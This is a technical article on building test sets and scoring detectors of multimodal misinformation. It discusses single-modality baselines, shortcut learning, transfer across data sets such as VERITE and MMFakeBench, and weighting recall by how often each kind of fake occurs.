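Someone who constructs a fake knows exactly what changed and can make as many examples of each kind as a test needs. But constructing fakes also leaves traces, which a detector may learn more easily than the falsehood itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an extreme case, FACTIFY, a set of 50,000 claims that relies on automatic labels and official news accounts. Detectors reached 99–100% accuracy on its "refute" class by using shortcuts.

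Collected fakes include the jokes, allusions and bad screenshots that constructed ones usually lack, but they are limited to posts that fact-checkers chose to examine and that were still online afterwards. Rothermel and colleagues had to discard 105,000 fact-checks, more than half of those remaining at that stage, because they couldn't retrieve any of the original posts for them. Deleted posts are therefore missing, and they may include some of the most harmful.

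The larger problem is that a model's training data may include fact-checks of the claims it is tested on. Language models learn from the public web up to a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Rothermel and colleagues tested models without web search on claims from before and after each model's cutoff. The average error rose from about 0.6 on the earlier claims to more than 0.8 on the later ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The error also rose on text-only claims, so the increasing share of videos doesn't explain the change.

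For most projects, it is practical to train on constructed fakes and test on recent collected ones. The training data should combine several constructions, so that no single editing program or source of text predicts the label. If a detector does much worse on the collected posts, its makers should look for a shortcut in the training data before redesigning the network.

### Assembling a test set

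No existing collection combines reliable labels for both questions, enough honest posts and only recent material, so a serious evaluation usually needs its own test set. A useful one can be fairly small, and the plan below uses 2,200 posts.

| Image | Does the text fit? | Example | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Yes | Ordinary news | 500 |
| Photograph | Yes | Genuine post that looks suspicious | 500 |
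| Generated, and openly labeled as such | Yes | Illustration of a documented event | 200 |
| Photograph | No, visibly | A flood under a caption about a fire | 200 |
| Photograph | No, wrong origin | The Malmö arrest described as one in Rome | 200 |
| Altered or generated, presented as a photograph | Yes | The elderly couple in Paris | 200 |
| Altered or generated | No | A generated flood under a caption about a fire | 200 |
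| Photograph | Yes, but the story is invented | A false claim with a suitable illustration | 200 |

With 200 posts of a given kind, a measured recall of 80% means the true value is probably between about 74% and 85%. With 50 posts, the range is about 67% to 89%. The test set needs more honest posts because false alarms are rarer. If a detector wrongly flags 12 of the 1,200 honest posts, its false positive rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.7%.

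**Fabrication and mismatch need separate labels.** One field should record whether someone generated or altered the image, and another whether the text is right about what the image shows and where it came from. Both need an "unknown" option. A third field should record whether the news itself is true. Labelers should fill in all three even if they find a fault in one. In VeriTaS, a picture in the wrong context ends the assessment, so nobody records whether the rest of the claim was true.

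Two people should label each post independently and note the evidence for each label, such as the earliest known copy of a photograph. They will need training. Rothermel and colleagues recruited 46 people online to check their labels, and only 24 passed the screening that followed a tutorial video. If the labelers still disagree about a post after discussing it, the post should go into a separate group, because there is no agreed answer to score a detector against fairly.

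Training and test data should include honest posts that look suspicious, such as an old photograph with its correct date, two different captions that are both true, a witness's blurred picture, or a real notice photographed at an angle. Without such posts, a detector can get a low false positive rate by learning that genuine news is sharp, recent and professionally written.

Generated images with true captions are just as important, because they show whether a system confuses "generated" with "false". They should include both openly labeled illustrations and fake photographs of real events.

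The genuine and fake posts should also have similar topics, sources, text lengths and image formats. If all the genuine pictures are newspaper files and all the fakes are screenshots from X, the detector can easily separate them by source or format without learning to recognize fake news.

**Training and test data are best split by event and by date.** All copies, crops and edits of an image belong in the same set, along with other posts about the same event. A random split can separate them. *The PS-Battles Dataset*, for example, contains about eight edited versions of each original, so a network could be trained on one version and tested on another. Translations belong together too, because fact-checkers such as AFP publish the same check in several languages.

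The test posts should be newer than the training posts and newer than the knowledge cutoff of every model in the system, including any pretrained model that only turns text or images into vectors. A system that searches the web should retrieve only pages published before the post appeared. The test set expires, since the next generation of models may have trained on it. Renewing it needn't be expensive. VeriTaS adds 1,000 claims each quarter for about $660 in model fees, plus about 116 hours of computing on in-house graphics processors. Posts too old for testing can then move into the training data.

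## Scoring a detector on each kind

A detector can get a high overall score because the test set contains a shortcut, or because most of the fakes are the kind it detects well. Checking for shortcuts comes first, because recall on mismatched posts means little if the detector never compares the text with the image.

### Text-only and image-only baselines

A single-modality baseline is a detector that receives only the text or only the image of each post. If the baseline scores as well as the full detector, which receives both, the full detector's score doesn't show that it compares the text with the image. The baseline should have the same design and training data as the full detector, so that only the input differs.

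Papadopoulos and colleagues, who built VERITE, ran such baselines on two older test sets. VMU-Twitter comes from a 2016 competition on verifying images and contains tweets about pictures. COSMOS is the test set of the program that compares two captions, but here the researchers used it as 1,700 image-caption pairs. They converted images and captions to vectors with CLIP and trained a small network on the image vectors, the caption vectors, or both. They combined the vectors with and without attention between them. The table gives accuracies in percent.

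| Test set | Text only | Image only | Both, without attention | Both, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | 74.7 | 83.7 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| COSMOS | 72.6 | 64.4 | 66.9 | 61.8 |

The network did best with only the image on VMU-Twitter and only the text on COSMOS. On VMU-Twitter, the image-only network even beat the best published detector, which used both image and text and scored 83.1%. These scores are slightly inflated because Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned their networks on the test set, as earlier researchers had. When they tuned on separate data, the image-only network still led, by 81.0% to 77.3%.

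The COSMOS row shows the most successful of nine training sets. The text-only network beat both combinations with five of the nine, all of which contained edited captions or false captions written by people. It had probably learned how such captions are worded. It did no better than guessing with training sets that only paired true captions with the wrong photographs.

Swapping captions is a quick way to find the same problem in a finished detector. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their combined network one VMU-Twitter image with its own caption, then with the captions of two other images. The network classified all three pairs as "true", so the caption evidently made no difference.

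### Why one modality was enough

Papadopoulos and colleagues blame what they call asymmetric misinformation, in which one modality contains the falsehood and the other adds little. It includes false claims with a loosely related picture, and altered pictures whose captions repeat what the picture shows. In a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs, they put 41% in the first group and 7% in the second. In the remaining 52%, the caption misdescribed the image.

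The explanation fits both test sets, since most images in VMU-Twitter are manipulated or digitally created. But VMU-Twitter has about 16,000 training tweets for 410 images. A network trained on the same picture with about 40 different texts, usually with the same label, can learn to ignore the text whether or not the picture is altered.

VERITE leaves out asymmetric pairs and reuses its images and captions under different labels. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with 338 fact-checks, 260 from Snopes and 78 from Reuters, and made as many as three image-caption pairs from each.

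| Image | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge near Murmansk | It collapsed near Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020 | True |
| The bridge near Murmansk | It collapsed in 2022, during the Russia-Ukraine war | Miscaptioned |
| A collapsed bridge in Chile | It collapsed near Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020 | Out-of-context |

The Murmansk photograph appears once with a true label and once with a false one, and so does the true caption. A program given only the photograph or only the caption can't tell which label applies. The researchers also deleted giveaway words such as "supposedly" and gave the true and false captions the same sentence structure.

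The balancing is incomplete, because the false caption and the Chilean photograph each appear under only one label. A text-only program that recognised all 338 false captions and classified every other caption as true would get 676 of the 1,000 pairs right. In practice, the text-only networks reached at most 43.7% and the image-only ones 37.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. The best network with both inputs reached 52.1%. The wording of the false captions still helped the text-only networks, but much less than it could have.

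Reusing captions matters. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only the true and miscaptioned pairs, each caption again had a single label, and the text-only network reached 64.8%, compared with 64.5% and 58.4% for the two combined networks trained on the same data. So leaving out asymmetric pairs wasn't enough to remove the text-only network's advantage.

### What a baseline score means for each kind

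A forensic detector can recognise a generated picture without the caption, so a high image-only score isn't always a fault. The baselines should therefore run separately on each kind of fake, with the same genuine posts each time.

| Kind of fake | Image-only baseline does well | Text-only baseline does well |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or generated image | Expected, though the traces may come from a single generator | Probably a shortcut in wording or topic |
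| Mismatched, with an unaltered image | Probably a shortcut, such as image format or source | A shortcut, or a claim that is implausible without the picture |
| Invented story with a suitable photograph | Probably a shortcut | Expected if the program checks the claims, otherwise probably a matter of style |

Large models complicate the text-only column because they draw on facts outside the post. A model with information about where Greta Thunberg was in October 2026 could reject the post about Rome without the photograph. That verdict on the claim would be legitimate, but it wouldn't show that the model had detected the recycled picture.

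Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest in their conclusion that a system could first determine whether the falsehood is in one modality, then choose a single-modality or combined detector.

### Bias in single posts

A baseline describes a whole data set, but some posts in it may need both modalities and others only one. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to sort individual posts automatically. To check the results, three people judged 300 posts from Fakeddit and 300 from MMFakeBench. They considered 75% of the Fakeddit posts balanced, 15% biased towards the image and 10% towards the text. For MMFakeBench, the shares were 74%, 13% and 13%.

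Those numbers look milder than the result from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who examined 300 Fakeddit posts themselves and put about 45% in the asymmetric group, mostly because of manipulated images. The two teams used different criteria, and a manipulated image can contain the whole falsehood even if a person needs the caption to notice anything wrong.

The automatic method combines three measures by majority vote. One measures how far a vision-language model's answer depends on its attention to the image and to the text. Another estimates the effect of blanking out parts of either. The third uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. It gives a detector a value V of 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right answer from one modality and 2 for a right answer from both. The credit for each modality is:

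image = ½ [V(image) + V(both) − V(text)]

text = ½ [V(text) + V(both) − V(image)]

Suppose the image-only detector is right, the text-only detector is wrong and the combined one is right. The image gets ½ (1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the text gets ½ (0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the post is biased towards the image.

Subtracting one credit from the other leaves V(image) − V(text), so the combined detector does not affect the result. Under this measure, a post counts as balanced whenever the two single-modality detectors are both right or both wrong. That includes posts for which either modality alone is enough, which cannot test whether a detector compares the two.

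The majority vote matched human judgments on 79.3% of the Fakeddit posts and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench posts, while labeling every post "balanced" would have matched about 75% and 74%. The method is more useful as a filter. Keeping only the MMFakeBench posts it labeled balanced would reduce the share of biased posts from 26% to about 14%. But the result depends heavily on which detectors are used. When Lin and colleagues replaced the image-text detector, agreement on MMFakeBench fell to 60.0%. For a test set of a few hundred posts, it is safer to have people judge every post.

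### Removing the text or the image

Removing a modality from a trained detector shows how much that detector relies on it, while training a baseline on one modality shows how well a detector can do with that modality alone. Sharma and Patil ran experiments of the first kind, withholding text or images from detectors built from five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of combining them and three simple classifiers. These made 225 combinations for each of three data sets, or 675 detectors. They tested each one on its own data, without the text, without the image and on the two other data sets, which took 3,375 experiments in all.

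Their main measure is macro-precision, the average of the precision for fake posts and the precision for genuine ones. The table shows the detectors' average loss in macro-precision, in percentage points, with the losses in ROC-AUC for comparison. VLDBench is a collection of 31,339 news articles with images.

| Data set | Macro-precision lost without text | Macro-precision lost without images | ROC-AUC lost without text | ROC-AUC lost without images |
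|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 6.5 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 17.1 |
| MMFakeBench | 6.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| VLDBench | 1.4 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 |

The contrast between MiRAGeNews and MMFakeBench makes sense, because every fake in MiRAGeNews has a generated picture, while MMFakeBench mixes several kinds.

Sharma and Patil conclude that detectors depend mainly on images. The drop in scores after removing a modality exaggerates this dependence, because nobody retrained the detectors. In one group of MiRAGeNews detectors, the classifier combined a probability from the text with one from the image. Without the image, macro-precision fell from 91.4% to 47.9%, but ROC-AUC fell only from 96.5% to 87.3%, so the text alone still ranked most fakes above most genuine posts. Precision fell so far because the threshold suited two probabilities rather than one. A baseline trained on text alone would have done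 much better than 47.9%.

Anyone testing a detector should therefore run it without images and also retrain a text-only baseline. If the detector does far worse without images but the baseline does well, the text contains enough information to predict the label, and the detector doesn't use it much.

Removing a modality can also expose a problem with how a detector handles one kind of fake news. If a detector scores just as well on mismatched posts without their captions, it can't be relying on the captions. The same result on posts with generated pictures would not indicate a problem.

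### Testing on another data set

The table breaks down Sharma and Patil's transfer results by direction. The "trained on the same data" column shows the average for detectors trained and tested on the target data set. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-precision | Macro-precision, trained on the same data | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 63.3 | 88.3 | 67.7 |
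| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 62.6 | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 54.5 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 52.6 | 73.2 | 54.7 |
| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 52.0 | 88.3 | 53.1 |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 49.3 | 62.8 | 48.9 |

Random guessing gives a macro-precision of about 50%, so half of these transfers are little or no better than guessing. Even a small loss in points can remove most of a detector's advantage over guessing. Going from MMFakeBench to VLDBench lowered macro-precision by only 8.3 points, the smallest loss of the six, but detectors trained on VLDBench itself were just 12.8 points above guessing, so the transfer removed about two-thirds of that advantage. Going from MMFakeBench to MiRAGeNews also removed about two-thirds, but there the loss was 25.1 points.

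Design choices made much less difference than the data. When training and test data came from the same collection, the choice of image encoder changed macro-precision by 7.5 points on average, the text encoder by 2.0, and the method of combining their vectors by 1.9. Joining the vectors before classification gave the best results, but its lead over the alternatives shrank from about 1.8 points on data from the same collection to 0.7 on unfamiliar data. A vendor's results on outside data are therefore more useful to a buyer than its choice of network.

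A transfer score is easier to interpret if it covers one kind of fake news at a time. A detector trained on MiRAGeNews may score poorly on MMFakeBench because it has not seen swapped captions. If it also misses the generated images there, it has probably learned the traces of particular generators. Sharma and Patil report only overall scores, so a low score could come from either problem or both.

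### Recall for each kind, with false alarms

After these checks, recall on each kind is worth reporting. Two versions of the network that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested on VERITE show how much an overall score can hide. Both were trained on news photographs paired with captions that people had written for other pictures. The second was also trained on captions with swapped names, places and dates. The figures are percentages.

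| Training data | Overall accuracy | True pairs recognised | Miscaptioned pairs recognised | Out-of-context pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written false captions | 49.0 | 81.7 | 13.0 | 52.5 |
| The same, plus captions with swapped details | 52.1 | 70.7 | 33.4 | 52.2 |

The two versions differ by three points in overall accuracy, but the second recognised more than twice as many miscaptioned pairs. It also wrongly flagged 29.3% of true pairs, compared with 18.3% for the first, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more pairs overall. A fair comparison would set their thresholds so that both wrongly flagged the same share of true pairs.

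A fake counted as "recognised" only if the network assigned it to the right kind. If the network labelled a miscaptioned pair as out-of-context, that counted as a miss, even though it had correctly judged the pair to be fake. A report on a detector should give both how many fakes of each kind it flagged at all and how many it assigned to the right kind. The first number shows how well the detector catches fakes, and an editor can use the second to decide whether to look for an original photograph.

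Both of VERITE's false classes contain mismatched posts, so a full evaluation also needs fabricated ones. Doing well on one kind doesn't mean a detector will do well on others. Zeng and colleagues found that SNIFFER and MiRAGe both did poorly on generated images with one wrong detail. The invented results below use part of the 2,200-post test set planned in the previous section.

| Posts | Number | Flagged | Rate |
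|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 200 | 190 | Recall 0.95 |
| Mismatched, visible | 200 | 170 | Recall 0.85 |
| Mismatched, wrong origin | 200 | 70 | Recall 0.35 |
| Genuine, ordinary news | 500 | 5 | False positive rate 0.01 |
| Genuine but suspicious-looking | 500 | 40 | False positive rate 0.08 |
| Openly labeled AI illustration of a real event | 200 | 60 | False positive rate 0.30 |

Recall on all mismatched posts is 240 / 400 = 0.60, but that average represents neither type well, because the detector is good at catching contradictions that a reader can see and bad at catching recycled photographs. The last row suggests that it also flags many generated pictures as false even when they are captioned as generated.

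All these rates must come from the same threshold. If the system runs two detectors and flags a post when either one flags it, the false positive rate should include false alarms from either.

Precision is harder to divide by kind. A genuine post is neither fabricated nor mismatched, so a false alarm on it can't be assigned to either kind unless the detector labels the type of fake it predicts. With those labels, the evaluator can count how many "altered image" predictions and how many "wrong context" predictions were correct.

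The false positive rates also need to be weighted by how common each kind of honest post is. Across all 1,200 honest posts in the table, the rate is 105 / 1,200, or 8.8%, because the test set was built to include many difficult ones. Suppose 97% of the honest posts on a platform are ordinary, 2% look suspicious and 1% are AI illustrations. The false positive rate there would be 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.30, or about 1.4%.

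### Weighting by how often each kind occurs

The same calculation turns the separate recalls into one number for a particular platform. If s is the share of fakes that are fabricated and the rest are mismatched, then:

overall recall = s × recall on fabricated + (1 − s) × recall on mismatched

A detector with a recall of 0.95 on fabricated posts and 0.60 on mismatched ones has an overall recall of 0.635 if 10% of the fakes are fabricated and 0.775 if half are. A test set with equal numbers of each kind would therefore give a recall 14 percentage points too high for a platform where 10% of the fakes are fabricated.

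The weights can also change which detector scores better. Suppose a second detector has a recall of 0.70 on fabricated posts and 0.75 on mismatched ones, with the same false positive rate as the first.

| Share of fakes that are fabricated | First detector (0.95 and 0.60) | Rival (0.70 and 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.635 | 0.745 |
| 37.5% | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 50% | 0.775 | 0.725 |

The rival detector catches more fakes when the share is below 37.5%, and the first detector catches more when it is above. Someone choosing between them only needs to know whether the platform's share is above or below that figure.

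A platform that cares most about exposure could reasonably weight each fake by its views instead of weighting by frequency. An AI-generated video with six million views would then count for more than thousands of recycled photographs that hardly anyone saw.

### How common each kind is

The best historical figures come from Dufour and colleagues, who analysed about 136,000 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. In the most recent part of that period, about 80% of the claims involved images, video or audio. False context was the most common type of image manipulation, and the image itself was often unmodified. AI-generated content was rare until spring 2023 and then increased sharply, but simple methods still made up the majority when the survey ended.

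In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 misleading X posts that users had flagged with Community Notes from January 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model to classify each post as AI-generated or not, based on its notes. This method doesn't rely on a forensic detector, but it can find only the AI content that a note's writer recognised and mentioned. The posts classified as not AI-generated are also a mixture of recycled photographs, hand-retouched photographs and false text without a picture.

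The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) has more recent figures from its network of fact-checkers. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) reports that 35 organisations in the EU and Norway published 1,525 fact-checks in September 2026, and 235 of them (15%) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI. In July the figure was 253 of 1,397 (18%), down from peaks of 20% in January and March, according to Jornal Económico's *Notícias falsas criadas ou manipuladas com IA continuam a aumentar* (2026).

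These percentages measure the use of AI, not fabrication. They leave out hand-retouched photographs and stories invented without AI, and they may include generated pictures with captions that don't fit. The total also includes claims without any picture. If 80% of the September claims involved media, as in the later years of the survey by Dufour and colleagues, the 235 AI cases would make up about 19% of roughly 1,220 media claims.

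EDMO doesn't count cheapfakes, but they almost certainly still outnumber AI-generated content in fact-checks. On the same assumption, about 985 media claims in September didn't involve AI. Cheapfakes would outnumber the AI cases if they made up a quarter of those claims, and recaptioned photographs and videos alone probably make up that much. Their lead has narrowed considerably since 2022, when AI content hardly appeared in fact-checks.

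EDMO's list of the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe in September was also mixed. EDMO describes three as misleading content, such as footage said to show immigrant women in Amsterdam queuing for free childcare. The fourth was AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and the fifth, about Ukrainians forcibly taken to the front, was either misleading or AI-generated.

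With a fabricated share of 15%, the detector with recalls of 0.95 and 0.60 would have an overall recall of 0.65. If hand-edited pictures and other inventions raised the share to 30%, its overall recall would be 0.71. The rival would do better in both cases, at about 0.74.

### How the choice of fact-checks skews the shares

Fact-checkers choose claims that seem important and that they have some chance of settling, rather than a random sample of false posts. This can distort the shares of the two kinds in either direction. A recycled photograph is easy to refute once a reverse image search finds the original, so fact-checks may contain too many mismatches. A generated picture is also easy to refute if it has a readable watermark. But a convincing generated picture without a watermark, or a private photograph with the wrong town in its caption, may never get a published verdict.

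The number of fact-checks also reflects the number of claims, not posts. One article may cover a picture that thousands of accounts have copied, while hundreds of different AI pictures from a page that posts them for money may get none. EDMO suspects that money was the motive behind September's AI videos of the floods and of an eruption of the volcano Anak Krakatau.

The news also affects the shares, so a single month is a poor basis for choosing weights. In August 2026, when a migration crisis in Ceuta pushed immigration to about 22% of all fact-checks, the share involving AI fell. In September, immigration dropped to 14% and the AI share rose again. EDMO doesn't say whether these changes are connected. The contributing organisations also change from month to month, and their number rose from 30 in July to 35 in September.

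Two American websites, Snopes and PolitiFact, supplied more than a fifth of the fact-checks that Dufour and colleagues analysed, and all the fact-checks were in English. The shares they found may therefore be wrong for a platform in Nigeria or Brazil. Notes on X are skewed in a different way, because users add them to the posts they happen to notice.

A platform can estimate its own share of each kind of fake by having people label a random sample of posts, including posts the detector didn't flag. If the sample contained 300 fakes and 15% of them were fabricated, the true share would probably be between 11% and 20%. For the detector with recalls of 0.95 and 0.60, that puts overall recall between 0.64 and 0.67, which is precise enough for most decisions.

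Fakes are rare, so finding 300 of them this way may take a lot of labeling. Counting the detector's own correct flags instead would overstate the share of fabricated posts, because the detector finds them more easily than mismatched ones. If 150 of 1,000 fakes were fabricated, it would catch about 143 fabricated posts and 510 mismatched ones, so fabricated posts would seem to make up 22% of the total instead of 15%. Dividing each count by the recall for that kind corrects the error, provided that the recalls measured on the test set also hold on the platform.
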